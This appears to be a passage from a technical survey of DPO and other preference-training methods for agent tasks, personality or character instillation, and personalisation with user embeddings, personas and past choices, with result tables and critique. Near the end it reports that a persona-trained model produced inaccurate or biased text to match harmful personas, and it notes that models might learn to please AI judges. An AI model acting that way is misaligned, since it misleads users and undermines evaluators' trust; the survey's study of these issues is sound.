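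Chen and Yuille (2026) apply the same idea to agents in *Agentic-DPO*. At each step of an expert's trajectory, the model being trained proposes four actions for the current state, and the most probable one that differs from the expert's becomes the rejected action. Both actions belong to the same state, so no padding is needed. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a nine-billion-parameter model trained this way got 64.4 per cent of steps right, compared with 56.8 per cent for ETO and 45.6 per cent for SFT. Part of the gain over SFT comes from rewriting the training data in several formats, which by itself raised SFT to 52.4 per cent. With four billion parameters, Agentic-DPO led ETO by four points, but its score had a standard deviation of 9.0 points across three runs.

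On a simulated customer-service task, Chen and Yuille found that ETO averaged 20.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 11.8, so a single run could be misleading.

Their loss also keeps an SFT term after a separate SFT stage. Removing the term lowered a two-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a tool-use test from 90.9 to 72.5 per cent. An SFT term at this point therefore does not always harm agents, so the placeholders are a somewhat more likely reason for ORPO's and CPO's poor results on the phone tasks.

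Smaller units of comparison are not always better. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested several units on household, shopping and database tasks. With a seven-billion-parameter model, ETO averaged 63.5 per cent and a method that branches off at individual steps averaged 63.8, a difference well within the variation between runs. The paper's own method, which compares groups of consecutive actions that form a sub-task as well as trajectories and steps, averaged 67.3 per cent. Removing the group comparison lowered the score more than removing either of the other two. Logging out of an app takes several taps and protects privacy only after the last one, so a group could be the right unit there too.

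Some methods find the decisive steps without a hand-written list. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for points in failed trajectories where a different action would have led to success, and trains DPO on those. For phone agents, *MobileIPL* builds DPO pairs from intermediate reasoning steps by scoring the final actions and passing the scores back. Both methods optimise for task completion, which doesn't distinguish the two trajectories in the YouTube example because both complete the task. To find the steps that matter to a persona, a developer would have to return the phone to the same screen, try another action and check whether the result still respects the user's privacy.

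## DPO as a way to give a model a personality or character

A personality should show in whatever a model writes, so it is harder to teach than a style that researchers train and test on the same kind of text. Most studies of personality use the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compare DPO with describing the personality in the prompt, SFT on text that expresses it, and activation steering.

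Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes and leaves its weights alone. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, its hidden state $h$. To make a model more extraverted, a developer can run extraverted and introverted texts through it and subtract the average hidden state for the introverted texts from the average for the extraverted ones. This gives a direction $v$, which the developer adds to the hidden states as the model writes:

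$$\tilde h=h+s\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The constant $s$ sets the strength. If hidden states had only two numbers and the averages were (4, 5) for extraverted text and (1, 1) for introverted text, $v$ would be (3, 4), with length 5. A strength of 10 would then add (6, 8) to every hidden state.

### Training on high and low versions of a trait

For *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 100,000 short dialogues. They started with about 850,000 Facebook posts, each labelled with its author's Big Five scores, and trained a small Llama model on the posts for each trait. A larger Llama model then wrote replies to 10,000 social situations. At every token, the researchers halved the small model's scores for the possible next tokens and added them to the large model's scores, which pulled the reply towards a high or low level of the trait. Each situation has ten replies, two for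 each trait. For example, when a friend asks whether Karis feels better after a stressful moment, the highly agreeable reply is full of gratitude and the disagreeable one rejects the friend's sympathy.

For DPO, the chosen reply has the wanted level of the trait and the rejected reply has the opposite level. Both replies answer the same message, so the pair isolates the trait fairly well. The prompt names the trait and the level in both training and testing, so the trained models also had the benefit of a persona prompt.

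The table gives average scores on two questionnaires, the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the longer IPIP-NEO. Scores run from 1 to 5. Each cell lists the score for models meant to have a high level of a trait, then the score for models meant to have a low level, so the first number should be high and the second low. The one-line prompt only names the trait and level, while the fuller prompt adds a short description, written by GPT-4o, of how such a person behaves.

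| Model and questionnaire | One-line prompt | Fuller prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, BFI | 4.7 / 2.0 | 4.9 / 1.6 | 4.8 / 2.0 | 4.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, IPIP-NEO | 4.5 / 2.1 | 4.6 / 1.7 | 4.4 / 2.0 | 4.7 / 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, BFI | 5.0 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 1.4 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, IPIP-NEO | 4.9 / 1.4 | 4.8 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 1.2 | 4.9 / 1.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training beats prompting and that SFT and DPO do about equally well. Training's advantage over the one-line prompt is small and comes mostly from lower scores when the model is meant to be low in a trait. On the smaller model, the fuller prompt separated high from low trait levels more than DPO did (3.3 points versus 3.0 on the BFI, and 2.9 versus 2.4 on the IPIP-NEO). The researchers discount such prompts because the prompts' wording overlaps with the questionnaires. The overlap is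 a good reason to distrust the scores, but it doesn't show that a fuller prompt would work less well in conversation.

The two questionnaires can also give different results for the same training. After DPO on the 8B model, the versions trained for high and low neuroticism scored 3.5 and 1.1 on the BFI, a clear success. On the IPIP-NEO they scored 3.8 and 3.7, so the training appears to have made almost no difference between them.

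Scores on single traits also don't show how traits correlate with each other. Li and colleagues compared the trait correlations in the models' IPIP-NEO answers with those in the answers of about 619,000 people. SFT came closest to the human pattern, with a distance of 1.55, while DPO (2.06) was hardly better than prompting (2.10).

### Matching one person's answers

Because real people are rarely at the extreme of any trait, Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) tried to reproduce the answers of individual people in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*. Their dataset, PAPI, has the questionnaire answers of 307,313 volunteers. They picked 300 representative respondents and trained a separate model on each person's answers to a 120-question inventory. They tested the models on a 300-question version that includes the shorter one, so some test questions may also have been training questions.

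The error is the average distance between the model's answer and the person's on the five-point scale, calculated for each trait and summed over the five traits.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.62 | 7.54 |
| DPO | 7.45 | 7.21 |
| Written description of the person in the prompt | 7.03 | 7.12 |
| The person's 120 answers in the prompt | 5.96 | 5.21 |
| Activation steering | 4.41 | 4.74 |

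DPO did worse than both prompts, and may well have done no better than a model that always chose the middle option. Its error of 7.45 is about 1.5 points per question. A model that always chose the middle option would be off by one point on every moderate answer and two on every extreme one, so it would average 1.5 points only if about half of the person's answers were extreme.

The way Zhu and colleagues built the pairs probably explains much of this. If the person's answer was "very accurate", the rejected answer was "very inaccurate". They left out neutral answers because these have no opposite. Such pairs teach a model whether the person agrees with a statement but not how strongly. If someone answered "moderately accurate", the pair would give the model no reason to prefer that answer to "very accurate", although choosing "very accurate" would increase the measured error.

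The training was also heavy for so little data. Each model trained for 250 steps of 16 pairs, a total of 4,000 pairs drawn from at most 120 different ones, so it passed through the data at least 33 times. The learning rate was 50 times the one Li and colleagues used. So many passes could easily have pushed probability towards answers that were neither the preferred nor the rejected answer in a pair.

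Other fine-tuning results on the same model support the view that the set-up was at fault. Ordinary fine-tuning with a QLoRA adapter, the same type used for DPO, gave an error of 5.04, and fine-tuning all the weights gave 4.89. A small adapter can evidently learn a person's answers much better than the DPO adapter did here.

The steering method, personality activation search (PAS), works on attention heads, the components of a model that combine information from different tokens. For each head, a simple classifier learns to separate statements the person would agree with from others. PAS then shifts the 24 or so heads with the most accurate classifiers and searches for the shift strength that gives the lowest error. This search optimises the kind of distance that the test measures, which DPO's pairs do not capture. PAS needed about a fifth of DPO's optimisation time.

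GPT-4o and human judges both rated PAS closer than DPO to the target person when the models described how they would act, think and feel in various situations. These tests covered only a few people. GPT-4o also compared PAS with the ordinary QLoRA adapter, and preferred PAS in 42 per cent of comparisons and the adapter in 23 per cent, with the rest tied.

### Whether questionnaire scores carry over to behaviour

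Earlier research found that models' questionnaire answers predict their behaviour poorly, but it did not test models trained towards a personality. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tested such models in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*. They trained or prompted models to be more or less extraverted. To measure the result, they gave the models a questionnaire, had GPT-4o rate what the models said they would do in everyday situations, and used a classifier to score the models' essays for extraversion.

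SFT and DPO did well on the questionnaire but fell behind on the situations and essays. Prompts with several example statements separated introverted from extraverted essays best, although the model's answers to the situations under these prompts were nearly all at the extremes. Steering a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt on both the situations and the essays. The results for the other traits were similar.

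The essay scores are weak evidence on their own, because the classifier assigned the correct yes-or-no label to only 61 per cent of human essays it had not seen. But the situation test gave consistent results, and together they make it likely that the questionnaire overstated what DPO had taught the model.

Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite with their own classifier. They had their models reply to new social situations, and the classifier recognised the intended trait significantly more often after DPO than after SFT or with prompting alone. SFT and prompting did about equally well.

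Part of the disagreement probably comes from this classifier, which was trained on the same Facebook posts that shaped the training dialogues. It was 94 per cent accurate on further posts but apparently below 60 per cent on student essays. DPO trains a model to exaggerate whatever separates the high replies from the low ones, and the classifier relies on those same signals. A high score could therefore mean a more recognisable personality or just more phrases typical of the posts.

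The training data could explain the rest. Li and colleagues both trained and tested on dialogue. The trait data in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' study are statements that do or do not fit a given trait, much like questionnaire items. Learning which statements to favour prepares a model well for a questionnaire but gives it very little practice at writing an essay.

Two graduate students compared replies from the *BIG5-CHAT* dataset with those of the 70B model prompted with the same trait. They found the trait better expressed in the dataset's replies 50 per cent of the time and in the prompted replies 10 per cent of the time, with the rest tied. The dataset's replies therefore expressed the traits better overall than prompting alone did, but no human judged the trained models, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement they learned.

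### Emotions, training length and text quality

Banayeeanzade and colleagues give fuller figures for emotions such as anger and joy. These are passing states rather than traits, but the methods are the same. The table shows selected results for Llama 3.1 8B. Free-text accuracy is the share of open-ended answers in which GPT-4o identified the intended emotion, and self-report accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model selected that emotion as its own. Fluency and coherence are rated from 1 to 5.

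| Method | Free-text accuracy | Self-report accuracy | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 74.6 | 100.0 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering two middle layers | 74.5 | 98.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Steering all layers strongly | 92.4 | 33.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT, 2,048 steps | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO, 128 steps | 57.8 | 34.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

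DPO had the lowest free-text accuracy of these methods, 17 points below a one-line prompt that requires no training. Free-text accuracy can be higher or lower than self-report accuracy. Under strong steering, the model's writing showed the intended emotion 92 per cent of the time, but the model chose the right label for itself only a third of the time.

Training for longer with SFT generally strengthened the emotion with little loss of quality. Training for longer with DPO had an unpredictable effect on the emotion and consistently made the text worse. Steering gave the smoothest control over intensity, but strong settings ruined the text. Words such as "slightly" or "intensely" in a prompt changed the emotion only a little.

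Likelihood displacement could explain the decline in quality, but the researchers would need to track the probabilities of the chosen texts to confirm it. The comparison is also uneven, because the SFT run in the table used everyday sentences that a model had rewritten in an emotional tone, while the DPO run used social media posts labelled by emotion. Two such posts are likely to differ in author and topic as well as emotion, so DPO may have learned many irrelevant differences. A useful test would be to train DPO on pairs made up of a neutral and an emotional version of the same sentence.

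### Playing a character in a long conversation

A character in a story has to react to other people over many turns, which neither a questionnaire nor a single reply tests. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulation, using 1,000 personas created from the posts of real bloggers. The model under test plays one persona in a social scene, while another model controls the other characters. Three AI judges score the conversation on eight qualities, including knowledge of the persona, personality, immersion, adaptability and the richness of the interaction. If the judges disagree strongly, a fourth model settles the score.

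The researchers ranked conversations by different models and split the 50 best into 1,228 single replies for SFT on Qwen3-8B. They then trained the SFT model with DPO. For the DPO data, they paired conversations about the same persona, kept the 50 pairs with the largest difference in score, and split these into 665 preference pairs of individual replies.

SFT raised the scores by an average of 22 per cent over the original Qwen3-8B, and SFT followed by DPO raised them by 28 per cent. DPO improved on the SFT model by 5.2 per cent, so most of the total improvement came from imitation during SFT. DPO raised interaction richness by 15.7 per cent and adaptability by 14.7 per cent. If the 5.2 per cent is an average over the eight qualities, the other six improved by only about 2 per cent on average.

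DPO helped less with the parts of role-play closest to having a stable character. It must have lowered the model's immersion score, which was higher than GPT-4.1's after SFT but not after DPO. Personality was the only other quality on which the final model did not beat GPT-4.1. DPO seems mainly to have made the model a livelier and more responsive partner, which would be welcome in almost any character.

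The gain may also depend on the judges. Shi and colleagues chose the training conversations by their evaluation scores and then tested the trained models with the same kind of evaluation, so DPO could have trained the models to produce whatever the judges score highly. The combined scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68 overall and 0.56 for personality. That is respectable for a subjective quality, but a gain of a few per cent could still come from features that raise only the AI judges' scores. The experiment also lacks a model that received further SFT instead of DPO, so some of the gain might come from more training on good conversations.

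This is the most favourable of these results for DPO in open-ended dialogue, because DPO came after SFT and the preference pairs came from conversations. It is also the only one that measures what DPO adds to an SFT model, since the other studies use SFT and DPO as alternatives.

### What personality training does to reasoning

Li and colleagues also tested their models on reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. They report that SFT matched or beat DPO on the 70B model, while DPO generally beat SFT on the 8B model. The table averages the scores of the models with high and low trait levels. Both the 70B and 8B results count one exam twice because the models took it with and without worked examples.

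| Model | Tests included | Original model | One-line persona prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | All nine | 53.0 | 48.9 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | All except CommonsenseQA | 56.2 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | All ten | 47.2 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | The seven in the paper's average | 43.9 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 34.9 |

SFT's apparent improvement on the 70B model comes almost entirely from CommonsenseQA. The original 70B model scored 27.0 on this test, close to guessing, while the 8B model scored 51.8. The 70B model probably failed to answer in the expected format, and SFT corrected that. Without this test, SFT leaves the average unchanged and DPO lowers it by about five points.

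The persona prompt has roughly the same effect without any training, so part of the drop in scores under DPO may come from the model playing the character. The clearest case is high neuroticism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the original model scored 80.6, the prompted model 26.0 and the DPO model 15.2. The other nine DPO versions scored between 80.6 and 91.0, mostly above the corresponding SFT versions, so DPO did not generally damage the model's mathematics. The highly neurotic SFT version scored 76.0, perhaps because SFT taught the model to sound anxious while still attempting the problem.

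Role-play does not fully explain these results, because the highly agreeable model scored 69.0 on the MMLU exam questions with the prompt alone but 34.3 after DPO. Guessing would score 25. The BAPO study found a much smaller loss when it used DPO to teach writing styles.

On the 8B model, which method scores higher on average depends on which tests are included. The paper's overall average leaves out both coding tests and a test of social reasoning, and on the remaining seven the methods are less than a point apart. With all ten, SFT leads by four points. Each method also failed badly on a different test. SFT scored 13 on GSM8K, where DPO scored 55 and the original model 65. On HumanEval, a coding test, DPO scored 18, SFT 58 and the original model 60. These failures look more like damaged answer formats than lost reasoning ability, but someone would have to read the answers to check. Until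 then, the scores are better evidence that personality training can break a model's normal habits than that one loss preserves intelligence better than the other.

### No results for ORPO

None of these four studies trained a model with ORPO, so they do not show whether it would instil a personality better or worse than DPO. SFT's good results give some reason to expect that ORPO would do reasonably well, since it includes an SFT term. A direct test would be better than this inference, and the dialogue dataset's pairs of high and low replies would suit one. The test should include ORPO applied to the original model, ORPO's penalty applied after SFT, and a fuller persona prompt, with people judging the replies.

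## DPO when the model is told about the user

When researchers give a model information about its user and then train it with DPO, they change two things at once. To separate the effects, they need results for four setups: the starting model with and without the user information in its prompt, and a DPO model trained with and without it. Few studies report all four. Most also simulate the users, so one language model labels the preference pairs on a user's behalf and often another judges the results.

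### User embeddings

Li and colleagues, who pointed out that ordinary DPO assumes every user has the same preferences, proposed an early remedy in 2024 called P-DPO (personalised DPO). Each user has an embedding, which in their first experiments is ten vectors of the kind the model uses to represent tokens. The software places these vectors in front of the prompt. User $i$'s embedding is $e_0+o_i$, where $e_0$ is shared by everyone and the offset $o_i$ belongs to that user. Training adjusts both along with the model, so nobody has to describe the user in words. The loss is

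$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(m_i)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m_0)\big].$$

Here $m_i$ is DPO's margin when the model is given the user's own embedding, and $m_0$ is the margin when it is given only $e_0$. The reference model is given neither embedding. The second term trains the model on a default for people it has no data on. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms and was 0.5 in the first experiments.

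To test this, Li and colleagues took pairs of Reddit summaries judged by ten annotators and replaced the judgements with simulated ones, in which seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The model trained with plain DPO on the pooled pairs wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, as the theory of pooled preferences predicts. The P-DPO model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three.

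Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as ideal behaviour, since someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. The result shows that the embeddings captured each user's rule. It also shows that DPO can push a preference for short text as far as empty output when the simulated labels are perfectly consistent and no finite margin minimises the loss. This would not suit Ana, who wants terse answers but not empty ones.

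In a second simulation, each of the six P-SOUPS styles represented one user. With GPT-4 as the judge, P-DPO beat the untrained model in 88.9 per cent of comparisons and plain DPO in 90.9 per cent. Plain DPO had evidently gained little from training on six styles that form three opposed pairs, which fits the prediction that DPO changes a model little when users are evenly split. P-DPO also beat the untrained model in 70.2 per cent of comparisons when the untrained model's prompt described the correct style. The experiment didn't include a DPO model trained with those descriptions, so it doesn't show whether embeddings work better than written descriptions.

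A third test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 real people from 75 countries rated models' replies. Both P-DPO and plain DPO received the participants' descriptions of themselves. P-DPO won 62 to 66 per cent of comparisons, depending on the type of embedding. However, there were only 76 comparisons, from 20 participants, and GPT-4o judged them while role-playing as each participant. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so evenly matched models could each score above 50 per cent.

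Ten of the 20 participants were not in the training data. The model could use only $e_0$ and the written description for them, so knowledge of their individual tastes cannot explain any gain. A version of P-DPO without the written descriptions won 51 per cent of comparisons on these 20 people and 65 per cent on a larger sample of 70, which indicates how unstable the figures are.

### Personas in words

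People can't read an embedding, and other models can't use it. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, instead added written personas to existing preference data. They showed a large language model a prompt and its two responses and, for each response, asked for a one-sentence description of someone who would prefer it. Given personas from the best open model, GPT-4o correctly guessed which response each person would prefer 91 per cent of the time. Three PhD students found the personas for rejected responses nearly as plausible as those for chosen responses but thought they applied to fewer people. In one dataset, the words typical of personas for rejected responses were "to-the-point" and "concise", so Ana would be among the less common users there.

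They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT and DPO, including the persona for the chosen response in each prompt. Training used no personas for rejected responses, so the model had to generalise to serve users with those personas.

The table shows the percentage of the time this model fit the persona better than plain DPO, excluding ties. Prometheus, a language model trained to compare answers, judged the responses. BeaverTails contains requests for advice, HH-RLHF contains dialogue, and Mnemonic contains memory aids for vocabulary. "Common" personas come from chosen responses and "less common" ones from rejected responses. Each persona came from the most similar training prompt.

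| Dataset | Common persona, hidden from plain DPO | Common persona, shown to plain DPO | Less common persona, shown to plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88 | 66 | 66 |
| HH-RLHF | 74 | 55 | 71 |
| Mnemonic | 87 | 62 | 55 |

The first two columns show that most of the lead disappears when plain DPO is also given the persona. On HH-RLHF, it falls from 24 points above an even split to 5. Training with personas does help, but much of the apparent gain comes from having the persona in the prompt.

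Balepur and colleagues conclude that plain DPO struggles mainly with less common preferences. Their combined score for quality and personalisation supports this on average, with gains of 23.7 for rejected personas and 13.4 for chosen ones. The pattern is strong on HH-RLHF but reversed on Mnemonic. On BeaverTails it appears only when the persona comes from the test pair, which can reveal part of the answer. The judge is also weak, as it agreed with two of the researchers on only 62 per cent of three-way verdicts about personalisation.

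In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) made a more complete comparison. They simulated 50 famous people, chosen so that their views clash on topics such as politics and diet. GPT-4 picked the answer each person would prefer, and human annotators agreed with its choice 78 per cent of the time. The baseline was Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO for general helpfulness. The researchers started from an earlier version of Zephyr that had been through SFT but not DPO, used DPO to train it as one shared model on many of the personas, and tested it on the remaining personas.

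| Model | Persona in the prompt | Win rate against Zephyr without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Yes | 45 |
| Shared DPO model | No | 47 |
| Shared DPO model | Yes | 64 |

Neither Zephyr with a persona nor the shared model without one beat plain Zephyr, but the shared model with a persona did. Because Zephyr had its own DPO training, the second row compares two kinds of DPO data rather than DPO with no DPO. With only 100 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Still, the result suggests that a small model may need training with personas before it can use one well, and that a gain can depend on the loss and the information together.

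Tang and colleagues also asked whether a small model should first infer an explicit persona. They prefixed the prompt with an identifier, a few of the person's past choices, a description that Zephyr inferred from those choices, or one that GPT-4 inferred. For people not seen in training, the shared model ranked answers better with an inferred description than with the raw choices, and better with GPT-4's description than with Zephyr's. A user embedding computed from past choices did well on questions specific to one person but poorly on questions where people disagree.

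An explicit persona helps, but a small model is not good at writing one. Zephyr's personas had a word overlap of 0.23 with the right person's reference description and 0.22 with a random person's. For GPT-4's personas, the scores were 0.29 and 0.26, a larger but still small gap.

### Past choices and summaries

Most users will never write a persona, but they may be willing to pick between a few answers. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts a handful of a user's labelled pairs in the prompt and applies the preference loss to another pair from the same user. Trained this way across many users, the model learns to infer a user's preferences from examples, so it needs no further training for a new user. If Ana picks the shorter answer four times, those four choices go in the prompt before her next question.

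The training data were entirely synthetic. In the largest task, Roleplay, the researchers created 1,500 personas and had a language model choose on their behalf. (One sentence in the paper describes the personas as real users.) Early personas were too vague to settle many choices, so the researchers kept adding details until the choices became consistent. On average, the uncertainty of a label fell from about that of a 66/34 split to about that of a 97/3 split. People are probably less consistent than this, since Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

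The table shows win rates on Roleplay against the untrained Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that was given the persona. IPO is a variant of DPO that trains the model toward a fixed margin.

| Training | User information in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | A few past choices | 63.2 |
| SFT | A few past choices | 62.8 |
| IPO | None | 72.4 |
| FSPO with DPO | A few past choices | 81.3 |
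| FSPO with IPO | A few past choices | 82.6 |
| FSPO with IPO | Past choices, then the model's own description of the user | 90.3 |
| None | The true persona | 90.9 |

IPO without any user information beat the starting model 72.4 per cent of the time, and FSPO with IPO, which adds the user's past choices, beat it 82.6 per cent of the time. About two thirds of FSPO's 32.6-point gain over an even split therefore comes from preference training that is the same for everybody, and the remaining ten points or so come from the past choices.

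The last two rows fit the *WikiPersonas* finding that an explicit description helps. They also show that an untrained model given the true persona did as well as the best trained one, so on this task training mostly recovered information that a user could have typed. In *WikiPersonas*, by contrast, adding a persona to Zephyr's prompt did not help. The two studies used different models and personas, and neither result is likely to hold for every small model.

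*POPI* also uses a description of the user, but trains the summariser that writes it. One language model reads a user's past choices and writes a summary, and another answers with that summary in its prompt. Reinforcement learning trains the summariser, and the reward for a summary is minus the answering model's DPO loss when the summary is in its prompt. Afterwards, developers can also train the answering model with the same DPO loss.

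This design allows the information to change while the loss stays fixed. The table gives win rates against the untrained Llama 3.2 3B for simulated users, with GPT-4o as the judge. In ELIX, the model writes explanations for a given level of education, and in Review, it writes media reviews of a given tone and length. The margins of error are three to five points.

| Answering model | User information in the prompt | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
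|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Raw past choices | 49.3 | 53.5 | 35.3 |
| Untrained | Trained summary | 63.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 |
| DPO | Raw past choices | 56.1 | 89.5 | 38.7 |
| DPO | Ordinary summary | 40.4 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| DPO | Trained summary | 64.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 |

With DPO used throughout, changing the form of the user information changed the win rate by 24 to 31 points. Training the answering model as well as the summariser added almost nothing on ELIX, 7 points on Review and 15 on Roleplay. The DPO loss also shaped the trained summaries, so the improvement in the information is partly due to the loss. Equally short summaries from an untrained summariser did no better than long ones, so brevity does not explain why the trained summaries worked.

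The kind of information about the user also matters. On AlignX, a dataset built from forum discussions, DPO reached a reward accuracy of 92.5 per cent when the prompt contained raw demographic details, but only 56.0 per cent when it contained the user's past choices instead. The untrained model scores 50 per cent by definition.

The Roleplay results are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, *POPI* has no DPO model without user information, and Singh and colleagues found that such a model (trained with IPO) can win 72 per cent of the time on this task. Second, *POPI* treats DPO with raw past choices as covering methods such as FSPO, but that baseline scored 38.7 per cent, while Singh and colleagues reported 81.3 per cent for FSPO with DPO. Both studies started from the same model. The amount of training data, the settings and the judging procedure could all have contributed, but the gap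 of more than 40 points is larger than most of the differences either paper sets out to explain.

The model with that 38.7 also had a reward accuracy of 65.3 per cent, so it had become better at ranking answers for each user even though the answers it wrote had become worse.

### The same information with another loss

DPO did clearly better than SFT in three studies that gave both methods information about the user. On Roleplay the gap was 18.5 points. Balepur and colleagues compared their persona-trained models with a model prompted with examples but no personas, using only answers with the same number of sentences. Excluding ties, the SFT model won on personalisation 53 per cent of the time on BeaverTails and 73 per cent on Mnemonic, while the DPO model won 97 and 93 per cent of the time. Their DPO model had already been trained with SFT, so these figures measure the effect of adding DPO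 to SFT, not of replacing SFT with DPO.

The third comparison is in *GRAVITY*, which trained a model to rewrite book descriptions for 400 Amazon reviewers. The reviewers are real, but their preferences are inferred. GPT-4o inferred their values from their reviews, a classifier estimated their personalities, and the researchers turned these profiles into about 1,000 preference pairs per person. GPT-4o chose the DPO model's descriptions over the originals 82.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for SFT on the same profiles.

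This test does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the format of the training examples changed too. The SFT examples stated what a user with given demographics would most likely choose in a scenario. SFT also did slightly worse than putting the user's most relevant past reviews in the prompt, which scored 75.5 per cent without any training. A rewrite that used no information about the reader scored 63.5 per cent, so a good part of every method's gain comes from livelier writing.

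Richer profiles seem to have mattered less here than the choice between SFT and DPO. DPO on pairs based only on demographics scored 79.0 per cent, within four points of the full method. But the pairs also differed in other ways, and removing the pairs about interests from the full method lowered its score by about ten points.

Replacing DPO with another preference loss had much less effect. Singh and colleagues found a difference of 1.3 points between DPO and IPO, and *POPI*'s win rate on ELIX was 64.0 per cent with either. But IPO did far worse than DPO when Jin and colleagues compared losses on customer reviews, so this similarity probably depends on the settings.

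None of these studies reports a result for ORPO. *POPI* cites it only as related work, although both *POPI* and Li and colleagues argue that their frameworks should work with other preference losses. IPO is a poor substitute for testing ORPO because it keeps DPO's reference model. ORPO might trail DPO because at a small $\lambda$ it is mostly SFT, and SFT did badly with user information. But ORPO's penalty also uses the rejected response, and these results suggest that learning from rejected responses is what helps. Training an ORPO model with the same personas or past choices in its prompt would take little compute and provide better evidence than either argument.

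### Tests with real people

Balepur and colleagues ran the only human test in which plain DPO was given the same user information as the new method. Eight students wrote 144 personas for 12 questions and rated both models' replies from 1 to 5. For the BeaverTails questions, the persona-trained model's replies were significantly more personalised and answered the question equally well. For the HH-RLHF questions, the improvement was small. These results agree with the AI judge's and support a real benefit from training with personas, but eight people is a very small sample. Each student wrote three personas per question, so most were probably roles rather than self-descriptions.

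Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online panel, balanced by gender and continent. Each participant first chose between pairs of answers, and the FSPO model, which was trained on synthetic users, received those choices as input. The participants then compared its answers with a baseline's on 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the untrained model's 68.2 per cent of the time and to an SFT model's 72.3 per cent of the time.

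Training on invented users carried over to real ones, which is encouraging. But the human study had no DPO or IPO model without user information, and in the simulation such a model beat the untrained one by about as much as FSPO did in the human study. So people liked FSPO's answers better, but it is unclear how much of that came from personalisation. A simple check would be to give participants answers based on somebody else's choices. If they liked those just as much, personalisation would not explain the gain.

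The largest test, in *GRAVITY*, had 120 participants, 30 each from the United States, Brazil, Japan and India. They ranked three descriptions of each of ten books. The DPO model's description came first 61.3 per cent of the time, one from a pipeline of prompts 30.9 per cent and the original 7.8 per cent. Participants preferred the DPO version to the original 86.7 per cent of the time, and the pipeline's version to the original 78.9 per cent of the time. The pipeline also used a summary of the user, so the study suggests that training brings a benefit beyond prompting. The test did not include the SFT model, and the comparison of SFT with DPO relies on GPT-4o alone.

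### Sparse data and side effects

Researchers can create as many choices as they like for a simulated user. *GRAVITY* has about 1,000 pairs per person and *WikiPersonas* has 100 for training, while PRISM's real participants had about five conversations each. Dong and colleagues tested how well eight methods work with such limited data. They used reward models rather than models that generate text, so their results apply to DPO only indirectly.

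With 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each new user, the best method was one that, like FSPO, had learned across many users how to infer a taste from examples. It did almost as well as reward models trained on a full dataset for each user. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user hardly helped. However, the new users were simulated, and the best method failed to learn the directly opposed tastes in P-SOUPS. Many people would also expect a benefit before making even 30 choices.

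The method that beat separate models for each user was a reward-model version of P-DPO's embeddings, which can't adapt to a new user without further training. It only partly captured the preferences of the simulated user who agreed with the majority a third of the time, and a separate model for that user did better. Sharing what users have in common makes good use of sparse data, but it seems to work worst for users who differ most from the rest.

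Dong and colleagues found that safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20 per cent with the simulated users in P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM. These scores stayed about the same with the real annotators of Reddit summaries, whose tastes were more alike. The danger may come from tuning a model to strong, unusual preferences, whether the users are real or simulated.

Tang and colleagues measured side effects on a model that generates text. With a persona in the prompt, the shared DPO model did worse than plain Zephyr on reasoning for every persona tested. It did better on safety and factual accuracy, perhaps because GPT-4 had labelled the data. Results differed by up to ten per cent between personas. Without a persona, the shared model's scores were closer to Zephyr's, so a developer could leave the persona out for questions where the user's taste doesn't matter. This is an advantage over a separate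 adapter trained for one user, whose weights encode the preference regardless of the prompt.

A model trained to follow personas may also follow bad ones. Balepur and colleagues found that their model treated every persona as harmless and could produce inaccurate or biased text to match it. They suggest adding undesirable personas to the training data so that the model learns when not to comply.
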